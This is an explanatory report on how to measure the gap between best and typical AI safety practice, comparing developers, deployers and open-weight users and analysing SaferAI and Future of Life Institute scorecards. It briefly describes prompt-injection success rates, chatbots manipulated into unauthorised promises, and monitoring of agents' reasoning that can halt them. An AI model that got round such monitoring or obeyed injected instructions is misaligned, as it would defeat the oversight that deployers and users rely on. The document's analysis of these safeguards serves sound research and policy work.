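# Measuring the gap between best-practice and typical AI safety

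## Who is being compared, and which safeguards each group controls

In AI safety, the practice gap is the distance between best practice and typical practice on the same scale. Best practice is a reference level that a researcher has to specify for each comparison, such as the top-scoring company or an outside standard. Typical practice is the median of some population, such as all the businesses in one country that use AI. The practices are safeguards, which are any measures people take to prevent or limit harm from an AI system, from training a model to refuse certain requests to having an employee read its output before a customer does.

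A gap exists because a few companies train the most capable models and many more people deploy them. For GPT-6 Astra, one of its 2026 models, OpenAI describes stricter isolation during development, monitoring of everything the model does (including its written reasoning), and an evaluation of its behaviour that could block even internal use. A shop that puts a chatbot on its website does none of this, and mostly doesn't need to, because it pays to use a model that someone else has already tested. A fair comparison therefore depends on how much protection the model's provider already supplies.

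### Four groups

Frontier developers, such as the company behind a chatbot that a student uses to check an essay, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. There are few of them. In *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) counted at least 12 companies with a published safety framework, a policy for identifying, assessing and limiting severe risks.

Deployers use an AI system in their own work or offer it to customers, usually without having trained the model. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, describes a national airline whose chatbot made a customer a promise that contradicted the airline's bereavement policy. The customer sued, and a Canadian ruling required the airline to pay $812.02. Preventing this required someone to check the chatbot's answers against the policy, which takes no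 knowledge of how to train a model.

Downstream developers modify a model that another party built. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) count both fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, and scaffolding, the surrounding software that turns a model into an agent that can take actions, but they exclude anyone who uses a model unchanged. A small firm that fine-tunes an existing model to write up medical notes and sells the result to clinics is a downstream developer, while the clinics are deployers. Nobody knows how many downstream developers there are. Williams and colleagues point to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows modifications and grew from over 1,000 customer organisations to over 18,000 during 2023, but many of those customers may never have modified a model.

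The fourth group runs open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download and use without the developer's involvement. One example is a lawyer who runs such a model on an office computer so that client files never leave the building. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary ones.

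The groups overlap. A hospital that downloads a model, fine-tunes it on its own records and gives it to its nurses belongs to three of them. OpenAI, a frontier developer, also releases open-weight models. Classifying deployments rather than organisations often makes measurement cleaner, because the safeguards depend on how the model reaches the user.

### The layers of safeguards

Developers stack several safeguards because each one misses some attacks. Bengio and colleagues report that, by developers' own figures for models released up to July 2025, attackers given ten tries succeeded about half the time at prompt injection (feeding a model text crafted to get round its safeguards). If two layers each miss one attack in ten, and their misses are unrelated, together they miss one in a hundred. In practice one trick may beat both, so the true miss rate is higher, though two layers still tend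 to stop more attacks than one.

Developers apply the first safeguards during training. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training steers it towards answers like those they rated well. Developers add adversarial training, in which they attack their own model and then train it to resist those attacks. Some also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model learns less that it would need to refuse to share. The effects of all three are stored in the model's weights, so every copy of the weights carries them, although later fine-tuning can weaken them.

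Developers then test models before release for dangerous abilities and for ways to get around refusals. This testing prevents harm only if someone acts on the results. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger protections on new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help a person make biological weapons. Deployers are responsible for a smaller version of this testing. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises customers to attack their own application to check whether it wanders off topic and whether a user can persuade it to ignore its instructions.

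Separate filters outside the model screen what the user sends and what the model produces. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), a report from a meeting of more than 45 researchers and practitioners, notes that most closed models served through an API (an interface through which a customer's software sends requests to the model) come with some filtering built in. People who build on open models have to assemble their own filters from tools that often don't work together.

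Monitoring looks for patterns across many requests. OpenAI, which introduced its current checks with GPT-5, sorts requests by risk. An organisation that repeatedly sends requests rated high-risk gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it loses access. Customers can attach an anonymous code to each of their end users, so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole business. Because the codes are optional, counting how many customers use them is a useful way to compare careful customers with careless ones.

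An agent needs limits on what it may do as well as on what it may write. The strictest is sandboxing, which confines the agent to an environment from which it cannot, for example, post to the internet or edit a computer's files. But an agent whose job is to send emails is useless without email, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes more generally that sandboxing doesn't suit applications where the system has to act directly in the world.

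Human review is the fallback when the automatic layers fail. CoSAI would require every autonomous agent to have a means of immediate human intervention. Its sample scale of responses goes from an automated nudge for a minor breach, to a pause while senior staff investigate, to an emergency shutdown ordered by an executive. But reviewers tend to trust a system more than they should (automation bias), and no company can have a person review every message in a chat application with millions of users.

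The last layer is organisational: assessing risks before launch, planning for incidents, and naming who is responsible for what. If nobody settles those responsibilities beforehand, each party blames another when something goes wrong. CoSAI gives the example of a prompt injection that makes a customer-service chatbot expose personal data. The model's developer is responsible for the model's weakness to such attacks and for documenting it, and the cloud provider is responsible for keeping its customers' systems apart. The application's developer should have stopped the chatbot from reaching the data, and the deploying organisation should have classified the data and decided what the chatbot could see.

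### What a user inherits

An inherited safeguard is one that the original developer supplies and that still works in someone else's deployment. In the table, "lost" means the original developer's version stops working, even if someone builds a replacement.

| Safeguard | Developer's own product or API | Developer's fine-tuning service | Open-weight model hosted by a third party | Self-hosted open-weight model |
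|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Inherited | Inherited, but new training may weaken them | Inherited, unless someone has altered the weights | Inherited until someone removes them |
| Testing before release | Inherited for the model; user tests the application | Partly inherited: the service runs a basic check; user tests the rest | Inherited for the original weights; user tests the application | Inherited for the original weights; lost once anyone changes them |
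| Filters | Inherited; user adds any specific to the task | Partly inherited; depends on the service | Lost; the host may offer basic ones, user supplies the rest | Lost; user must supply |
| Monitoring of use | Inherited; coverage depends on the API | Partly inherited; depends on model and API | Lost; the host may monitor instead | Lost; user can only monitor itself |
| Limits on agents | Inherited in a finished product; user supplies through an API | User must supply | User must supply | User must supply |
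| Human review | User must supply | User must supply | User must supply | User must supply |
| Risk assessment and incident response | Developer covers the model; user covers the deployment | Developer covers the base model; user covers the rest | Host covers its servers; user covers the rest | User must supply |

Users generally have more work towards the right of the table, which matches how CoSAI and Microsoft divide responsibility for cloud services. CoSAI's matrix is a better guide to the customer's responsibilities than to the provider's. It marks the provider's side "provider-managed" in every column, even the one for infrastructure that customers run themselves. By CoSAI's definition, the provider offers no default controls there. Microsoft's advice that organisations start with finished products, and build custom models only if they have deep expertise, also fits the table, although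 Microsoft sells the finished products.

Even in the first column, safeguards marked "inherited" may not protect every customer equally. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews agents' reasoning and actions for signs that an agent has misread its instructions before, for example, deleting something. Customers who use the company's Responses API get this monitoring, and if their software preserves the conversation in certain ways, the system can also halt the agent. Customers on the older Chat Completions API don't get the monitoring, though other checks still apply. Two businesses can therefore run the same OpenAI model with different protection, perhaps without either knowing. The monitoring runs after the fact and cannot undo completed actions, so OpenAI tells customers to keep human approval for anything consequential.

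Fine-tuning services check modified models before customers can use them. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* says the company tests each customer's finished model in 13 categories of harmful output, such as instructions for self-harm, and blocks the model if too many examples in a category fail. Microsoft screens the training data as well. The checks are generic, and OpenAI tells customers to run their own too. This group of customers is also shrinking. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to newcomers in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from anyone after 6 January 2027. GPT-4.1, which customers could fine-tune, shuts down eight days later, along with its fine-tuned versions. Some of those customers will presumably give up on fine-tuning, and others may move to open-weight models, where nobody has to run such a check.

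With open weights, the developer's influence mostly ends once someone downloads the model. OpenAI warns in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that some businesses will need extra safeguards to match the protections in its own API and products. It called the report a "model card" instead of its usual "system card" because other people will build the systems and decide how to keep them safe. Developers can fix a flaw in a closed model for everyone at once, but they can't recall old copies of open weights or make anyone install a new version. A third-party host can take a model down or put a filter in front of it. On a private machine, only the owner controls the safeguards, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds no current method that gives reliable assurance once people can use and alter a model without limits.

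### Three gaps that people confuse

A "safety gap" in AI may mean the gap between the leading developers and the others. These developers all train models, so the same list of practices applies to all of them. For example, some have publicly committed to protecting their model weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, have made no public commitment.

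The gap between developers and deployers is harder to measure because no single list of safeguards suits both. For example, a bakery with an ordering chatbot has no reason to test for bioweapons knowledge. Scoring the bakery zero for not running those tests inflates the measured gap, while crediting it with everything its supplier does reduces the gap to zero. The sensible comparison covers the safeguards the bakery controls and whether it has left its inherited ones switched on.

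Each organisation also has a gap between what it documents and what it does. Few outsiders have checked whether frontier developers follow their own safety frameworks, and no standard audit exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

Documents are easy to count but are an unreliable measure of practice. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on the hosting site Hugging Face. They found a model card for 498 of them and safety-specific fields for 376, but a policy on acceptable use for only 106. A model's popularity was almost unrelated to how thorough its documentation was. Much of their analysis counts safety-related keywords, and they note that many cards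 offer only a stock warning that the model may produce harmful content, with no account of any test. Such a card can add to the keyword count even if nobody has done any safety work. Counts can also miss policies that exist. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, but Chae and colleagues left it out because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Leaving it out seems right for measuring what a person downloading the model will see, but not for measuring whether Alibaba has a policy.

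### Practices and outcomes

All of these gaps concern practices (what organisations do), which don't always match outcomes (the harm that follows). CoSAI also describes a car dealership whose chatbot a customer manipulated into agreeing to sell a 2024 Chevy Tahoe for $1. Setting no limits on what the chatbot could agree to was poor practice, but the story is famous mainly as a joke. The same omission in an agent that could issue refunds would lose real money. Conversely, a developer with excellent safeguards and hundreds of millions of users may still be involved in more harm than a careless firm with fifty users.

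Little evidence connects safety practices to outcomes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the real-world effectiveness of safeguards as an open question, and Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of harm by downstream developers "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because injuries are so hard to trace to a particular modification. A wide gap between best and typical practice is therefore a reason to look for harm, but it does not prove that harm has occurred.

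A government that wants to reduce harm could push ordinary deployers to adopt existing safeguards, or push frontier developers to invent better ones that downstream deployers could inherit. Whether the second option helps a deployer depends on the column of the table. A better filter run by the developer can protect API customers the same day, but it doesn't protect the copy of the model on the lawyer's office computer.

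## Choosing the practices and calculating the gap

A practice gap is the "best" score minus the "typical" score. To calculate it, a researcher has to list the practices, mark which organisations each one applies to, decide what counts as evidence, score each organisation, weight the practices, choose a reference level for "best", and choose the population whose median will count as "typical". Some of these choices can double the gap even if no organisation changes its practices.

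SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI developers manage risk, went through all seven when it scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers. It published its criteria, weights and scores, so outsiders can recalculate the results with different choices.

### Listing practices and marking who they apply to

SaferAI took its practices from industries that have managed catastrophic risks for decades, such as nuclear power and aviation, and adapted them to AI. The result is 65 criteria in four groups:

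- Risk identification is finding out what could go wrong.
- Risk analysis and evaluation is deciding how much risk to accept, and which measurements would show that a model has passed that level.
- Risk treatment is putting safeguards and security in place and checking that they keep working.
- Risk governance is settling who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits them.

Each criterion has its own checklist. For example, a developer does well on the criterion about stopping if it commits to pausing whenever it can't show that its safeguards are good enough, and explains how it would withdraw a model already in use.

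A list borrowed from older industries can include practices that no AI developer follows, so low scores are likely. SaferAI calls its list aspirational. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, drew its list from existing policies instead. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers nine elements that the same 12 companies' policies tend to contain, such as securing model weights and setting conditions for halting a release. METR compiled the list to describe the policies, not to grade them. A gap measured against such a list will leave out any practice that all the companies lack.

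All 12 of SaferAI's companies develop models, so one list of practices suits them reasonably well. A single list works less well for a mixed group. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes/no indicators drawn from promises the companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. But the average for securing model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues point out that some of the companies largely don't develop models, so a promise to secure weights hardly suits them. A zero could therefore mean that a company is careless or that it has little to secure.

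The remedy is to leave out whatever doesn't apply:

Score = sum of (weight × mark) ÷ sum of weights, counting only the practices that apply

A company that satisfies 18 of 30 equally weighted indicators scores 60%. If three of the indicators it failed concern securing model weights, and it has no model weights, excluding those three raises its score to 18 out of 27, or 67%. Researchers should decide which indicators apply before they see the results, because otherwise they could raise a company's score by excluding the indicators it failed.

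*AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes a list of 247 controls from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, with separate guidance for five roles, from the company that provides a model to the customer that uses it. Users pick the controls that fit their role before assessing themselves. Few people would answer a 247-item survey, but a researcher could borrow the division by role and use a shorter list.

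### Deciding what counts as evidence

A practice is stated if the organisation says it follows or will follow it, documented if there is a record that it was done, such as a test report, and verified if someone independent has checked.

SaferAI rated companies only on the practices stated in their frameworks. Its first round of ratings, in 2024, had also counted system cards and research papers. It dropped those partly because big companies publish more and could score well on volume, and partly because a paper may describe an experiment that the company never repeated. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find risks nobody has listed yet. Anthropic's framework doesn't promise to do this, so SaferAI gave the company 0% for looking for unknown risks.

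This decision affects how companies rank. SaferAI put Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that draws on wider evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Meta had written the more explicit framework, but that does not show it had the better safety programme.

SaferAI acknowledges that companies may not do what they write. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share test results. Other companies may do more than they write. SaferAI also marked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a developer could earn marks for defining a danger threshold even if the threshold was too high to catch anything.

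Only verification can settle such doubts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the first level, auditors typically spend a few weeks testing a model, reading documents and interviewing key staff. They take the company largely at its word, so they can't detect a gap between its paperwork and its practice. At the second, they spend months rerunning a sample of the company's own tests and reading its decision records, which lets them find such gaps in the areas they examine. The two highest levels, meant to expose deliberate deception, weren't yet feasible in January 2026. So "verified" should mean at least the second level when measuring practice.

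Brundage and colleagues guess, with wide uncertainty, that a second-level audit costs $1 million or more. At that price, auditing 12 developers would cost at least $12 million, which the industry could easily afford, but auditing thousands of deployers would be too expensive. A researcher who compares the two groups will therefore often have detailed records for the developers and only survey answers for everyone else, and some of the measured gap will come from this difference in evidence. It is better to use the weaker standard of evidence for both groups, even if that means ignoring good information about the developers.

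A score for a written policy also needs a version number. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of developers' frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The developers' own announcements didn't clearly identify 64% of the material changes, or 30% on a more lenient reading. An AI model did the first round of coding, and Zhu counted a change as a weakening if it both weakened and strengthened a commitment, so 75% may be a little high. Zhu also found nine files that developers had replaced at the same web address or under the same version label, so anyone scoring a framework should keep a copy of it.

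SaferAI's own results have become outdated in this way. Its top score went to version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic released a substantially different version on 24 February 2026. The new version drops the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do. Five leading developers now have new or fuller frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, though these still sometimes lack numerical thresholds and independent audits.

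### Scoring and weighting

SaferAI scored frameworks on each criterion from 0 to 100%. A framework got 0% if it didn't mention the subject, 10% if it only acknowledged it, 25% for a partial treatment, and 50% for a decent one with important gaps. The higher scores were 75%, 90% and 100%. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

One researcher scored three of the groups and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed every score for consistency. Together they read over 100 pages of frameworks and wrote over 100,000 words explaining their scores. They still describe the scoring as subjective, since there is no sharp line between a "partially" addressed criterion and a "moderately" addressed one. Reviewers who see someone else's score first probably also agree with it more readily than if they had scored from scratch.

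| Developer | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
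| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

Yes/no scoring would have made these companies look much more alike. METR found some form of accountability in all 12 policies, while SaferAI's median for governance is 20%. METR also credits xAI with securing its model weights, but SaferAI gave xAI 0% for its security measures because the company wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Amazon wrote nearly three pages on the same subject and gets the same tick from METR as xAI. The median company total on METR's list is 8.5 ticks out of nine, only about six percentage points below a perfect score.

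Changing the weights can reorder companies with close scores while having little effect on the gap between the top company and the median. SaferAI gave each of the four groups a quarter of the total weight. If governance counted for 15% instead, and the other three groups shared the rest equally, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic by 33% to 32%, but that gap would still be about 16 points.

### Choosing a reference level and a population

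The median developer scored 18%. Its gap to best practice has three possible values:

- 34 − 18 = 16 points, if best practice means the top company
- 54 − 18 = 36 points, if it means the peer ceiling
- 100 − 18 = 82 points, if it means SaferAI's full standard

The peer ceiling is the score of an imaginary company that copies the best practice found at any company on every criterion. Suppose one company scores 80% for testing and 20% for security, and another scores 10% and 90%. With equal weights both average 50%. A company that copied the first one's testing and the second one's security would score 85%. In general:

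Peer ceiling = sum of (weight × highest mark any company got) ÷ sum of weights

A regulator can use the ceiling to see how much it could require without requiring anything new, although a practice that suits one company may not suit another. The ceiling tends to be a little too high, because taking the highest of 12 marks on each of 65 criteria favours marks that were too generous over those that were too harsh. SaferAI's ceiling could also be questioned because the organisation helped write G42's framework, which supplies some of the best governance marks. But excluding G42's marks lowers the governance ceiling only from 75% to about 70%.

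The gap also depends on which companies are included. SaferAI scored companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a framework and had done so. Six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had made the promise but published nothing. If they are counted as zeros, which is reasonable when the evidence is what companies put in their frameworks, the median falls from 18% to 13.5%. Adding zeros for Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never made the promise and had no framework either, lowers it to 10.5%. With Anthropic's top score unchanged, the gap between it and the median grows from 16 points to 23.5.

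### Known practices that nobody copies, and practices nobody has

An adoption gap exists when a good practice is available but most organisations don't use it, and an innovation gap exists when nobody has worked out the practice yet. Closing an adoption gap takes pressure or help, while closing an innovation gap takes research. The peer ceiling roughly separates the two. Companies could close the distance from the median to the ceiling by copying each other, but none of them has what makes up the remaining distance to 100%.

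| Group of criteria | Median | Peer ceiling | Median to ceiling | Ceiling to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 points | 25 points |
| Treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 points | 46 points |
| Identification | 16% | 47% | 31 points | 53 points |
| Analysis | 17% | 39% | 22 points | 61 points |

SaferAI suggests that the governance gap is a failure to adopt known practices and that the analysis gap may reflect a lack of such practices. The typical company is about equally far from the full standard in all four groups. The gap in the fourth column is smallest for analysis because the best companies are bad at it too, so it doesn't show that developers are doing best there.

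For governance, SaferAI's reading is mostly right. The top marks went to a risk committee of senior managers at G42, board committees at OpenAI and Naver, safety drills at NVIDIA and named owners for each risk at Microsoft. Banks, airlines and nuclear plants have long had similar arrangements, so AI companies don't need to invent them. Some of the 55-point gap may reflect what companies wrote down rather than what they do, though. Microsoft and Amazon are large companies with established corporate governance, yet they scored only 25% and 21%, perhaps because they hadn't described it in their AI frameworks. A company that few people watch also risks little by making a promise. Companies outside the five leading developers hold the best mark on 16 of the 65 criteria, and SaferAI notes that they may be under less pressure to carry out what they publish.

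The interpretation of the analysis gap is weaker. Even there, the median is less than half of the ceiling, so most companies haven't adopted what their peers already do. Some practices above the ceiling are also well known. All 12 companies got 0% for stating the risk they would accept as a probability multiplied by a severity, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that aviation and nuclear power use explicit numerical thresholds. xAI already gives a severity (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) and would only need to add a probability. The best mark for asking regulators or the public how much risk they would accept was 10%, though this requires no scientific breakthrough.

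Developers have also dropped some practices. Google DeepMind used to define one of its danger levels partly by a number, such as AI progress at twice its 2020–2024 rate. The next version replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". xAI included specific thresholds in a draft but left them out of the final framework. The companies may have had good reasons, since a specific number can turn out to be wrong. But the peer ceiling covers only current documents, so it leaves out any practice that every company has abandoned.

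No one seems to have a way to show that an AI model stays within a numerical risk limit. A nuclear engineer can estimate the chance of an accident partly from decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail. There are no such records for an AI model helping someone build a biological weapon, and the next model may behave differently from the last. A company could set a limit of "less than a 1% chance per year", but it couldn't show that it was meeting it. The analysis gap therefore exists partly because companies haven't adopted available practices and partly because the methods don't exist. Separating the two requires checking, for each criterion, whether another industry or an earlier version of a framework already has the practice.

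### Handling silence

Many companies say nothing about a given practice, and evaluators usually score that silence as zero. Wang and colleagues did so, reasonably arguing that companies that make public promises should provide public evidence. This method measures disclosure well, but it is a poor measure of what companies actually do.

If k of n organisations show that they follow a practice and the rest are silent, the true share lies between k/n (if none of the silent ones follow it) and 1 (if they all do). In Wang and colleagues' study, five of 16 companies showed at least one practice for securing model weights, so the true share is between 31% and 100%. The gap between a leading company that has such a practice and the field as a whole is therefore between 0 and 69 percentage points.

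A researcher can narrow this wide range by asking the silent companies. Suppose four of the 11 answer, and one has the practice while three don't. Six of the 16 companies are now known to have it and three are known not to, so the share lies between 6/16 and 13/16, or 38% and 81%. In general, if m of the n companies are known not to have the practice, the upper limit is (n − m)/n.

Using the range avoids having to guess whether the silent companies resemble the others. They might be worse, because companies like to advertise their good work. But they might be no worse, because a careful company has a reason to keep quiet about security, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The range still depends on the other companies telling the truth. If they aren't, even the lower limit is too high. Medians need particular care, because once more than half of a group is silent, its median score could be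 anywhere from 0 to 100%.

### Counting organisations or users

SaferAI counted each company once, so Magic, a small developer, affected the median as much as Google DeepMind did. The alternative is to weight by users, which means ordering all users by their provider's score and taking the score of the middle user's provider.

The choice can reverse a result. For example, two countries might each have five companies that offer chatbots for booking medical appointments, four with 1,000 users each and one with 96,000.

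| | Score of the four small companies | Score of the large company | Gap to the top company, counting companies | Gap to the top company, counting users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 70% | 20% | 70 − 70 = 0 points | 70 − 20 = 50 points |
| Country B | 30% | 80% | 80 − 30 = 50 points | 80 − 80 = 0 points |

Country A has no gap and country B has a large one if we count companies, but the reverse is true if we count users. An inspector who has to visit every weak company in country B has four visits to make, so the count of companies is the right measure for planning that work. The count of users is the right measure for a patient who wants to know how well the typical chatbot user is protected.

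Weighting by user numbers also has drawbacks. Companies often keep these numbers secret, and one person may use several products. User numbers also don't measure what is at stake. A tool that helps choose drug doses for 200 patients deserves more attention than a game with a million players. If one company has most of the users, its practices alone determine what counts as typical. Publishing both the weighted and unweighted figures takes little work when the data exist, and a large difference between them suggests that the biggest providers are unusually good or unusually bad.

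### Why a hospital or a hobbyist needs a different list

A hospital that buys access to someone else's model would score close to zero on SaferAI's criteria, as would the bakery with its ordering chatbot, because neither has weights to protect or training to measure. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model on a home computer, with no board to oversee risk, would also score close to zero.

It is better to start from the purpose of each practice and work out what each group would do to achieve it than to simply delete the criteria that don't apply. Deletion alone would leave a short list that misses most of the hospital's own work, such as whether a doctor checks the model's suggestions before acting on them and whether staff know how to report a bad one.

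| Purpose | Frontier developer | Hospital using a supplier's model | Hobbyist fine-tuning at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find problems before use | Tests whether the model would help someone make a weapon | Tries the tool on past cases and compares it with what doctors decided | Checks whether the model still refuses what it refused before |
| Notice problems during use | Monitors requests across many customers | Has staff report wrong or harmful suggestions | Reads the output, and reads complaints if others use the model |
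| Stop | Halts a release or withdraws the model | Switches the tool off and returns to the old procedure | Deletes the model and takes down any copy shared online |

AI agents need yet another list, and the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products, has its own.

The hospital's gap should be its distance from the best hospital, or from a benchmark that combines what several hospitals do well. Subtracting its score from the developer's isn't informative, because 60% on the hospital's list doesn't mean the same thing as 60% on the developer's.

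## Scoring the leading developers

Frontier developers are easier to score than hospitals or hobbyists because there are few of them and the careful ones publish a lot. A researcher who needs an upper reference level can start with the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long campaigned for action against catastrophic risks from AI. About twice a year, the institute asks a panel of experts to grade the leading developers. The latest edition, from summer 2026, covers nine.

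### How the panel grades companies

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk assessment covers how companies test their main models for dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders get to test them before release.
- Current harms covers safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), privacy, known incidents and military work.
- Safety frameworks covers the same kind of written policy that SaferAI scored.
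- Existential safety covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and accountability covers legal structure and the protection of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing covers voluntary commitments, lobbying, and openness about incidents and about how models should behave.

Most of the evidence came from public documents, news reports and benchmark results. The institute also sent each company 35 questions on matters that companies rarely disclose, such as their financial ties to outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

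Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, deciding for themselves which indicators mattered most. The institute turned the letters into numbers (4 for an A, 3 for a B and so on, with about 0.3 added for a plus or subtracted for a minus), averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores. Because it keeps the individual grades confidential, outsiders can't tell whether a C means that the reviewers agreed or that some gave an A and others an F, and they can't try out different weights for the indicators.

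### The nine scores

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
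| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |
| Median | 0.88 (D-) | D- | C- | D | F | D- | D |

Z.ai, the Chinese company formerly called Zhipu AI, is in the middle of the nine, so its score of 0.88 is the median. The top company scored 2.66, which is 1.78 points higher, or nearly two letter grades. An A in everything would be 3.12 points above the median.

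Using the peer ceiling instead of the top company makes almost no difference here. In SaferAI's ratings, the ceiling was 20 percentage points above the top company, but SaferAI published marks on 65 criteria and the institute publishes grades for only six domains. Anthropic is the best or joint best in five. OpenAI leads in risk assessment, but both companies got a C+ there, so its lead is less than 0.4 points and adds less than 0.07 to the six-domain average, which puts the ceiling at 2.73 at most.

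The gap is widest in governance and information sharing, where the median company is more than two grades behind Anthropic, and narrowest in current harms, at about one grade. Outsiders can run benchmarks on any company's model, so the current harms grade depends less than the others on what companies publish about themselves. Part of the gap in the other domains may therefore reflect differences in how much companies publish. The current harms grade also counts scandals and lawsuits, which are more likely to involve companies with many users. Reviewers cited lawsuits over suicides against OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which probably also narrowed the gap.

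The leaders offer little to copy in existential safety. Reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at the top three companies, which scored higher than the rest mainly because of their research and their support for outside researchers. One reviewer argued that "detection is not prevention" and so doubted that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could be the main safety technique.

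### Objections to the scores

The four companies that ignored the survey also have the four lowest scores. Perhaps careless companies are less likely to answer surveys. But not answering also lowers a company's score directly, because the panel has less evidence and answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators.

The median also needs careful interpretation, because "typical practice" in this index partly means compliance with Chinese law. Z.ai, the median company, had no published safety framework. The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) attributes Z.ai's rating largely to Chinese regulation, which requires companies to label AI-generated content and report incidents.

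Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) raises the question of bias, since several reviewers share the institute's worries about advanced AI. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, which is more a policy view than a safety practice. If a sceptic dropped the existential safety domain, the gap would widen slightly, to between 1.8 and 2.0 points, because most companies fail that domain and the leaders barely pass.

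Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add whatever safeguards they need. The complaint is fair for indicators such as protecting safeguards from fine-tuning, since a developer has little control over a model that people have already downloaded. But it doesn't explain why Mistral came last. Mistral could publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy without changing how it releases models, and Alibaba, which also releases open weights, got better grades in four of the six domains.

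Some of the scores are already out of date. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, five weeks after the cut-off for evidence. DeepSeek, which had no framework in June, published a policy on systemic risks around the start of December, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026). Even a C for that policy would leave DeepSeek below Z.ai overall, so the median wouldn't change.

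### Whether the gap is widening

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) warned that the gap between companies was widening. A comparison with the following summer seems to confirm it:

| Edition and companies | Top company | Median company | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025, seven companies | Anthropic, 2.64 | xAI, 1.23 | 1.41 |
| Summer 2026, nine companies | Anthropic, 2.66 | Z.ai, 0.88 | 1.78 |
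| Summer 2026, the same seven as in 2025 | Anthropic, 2.66 | Meta, 1.32 | 1.34 |

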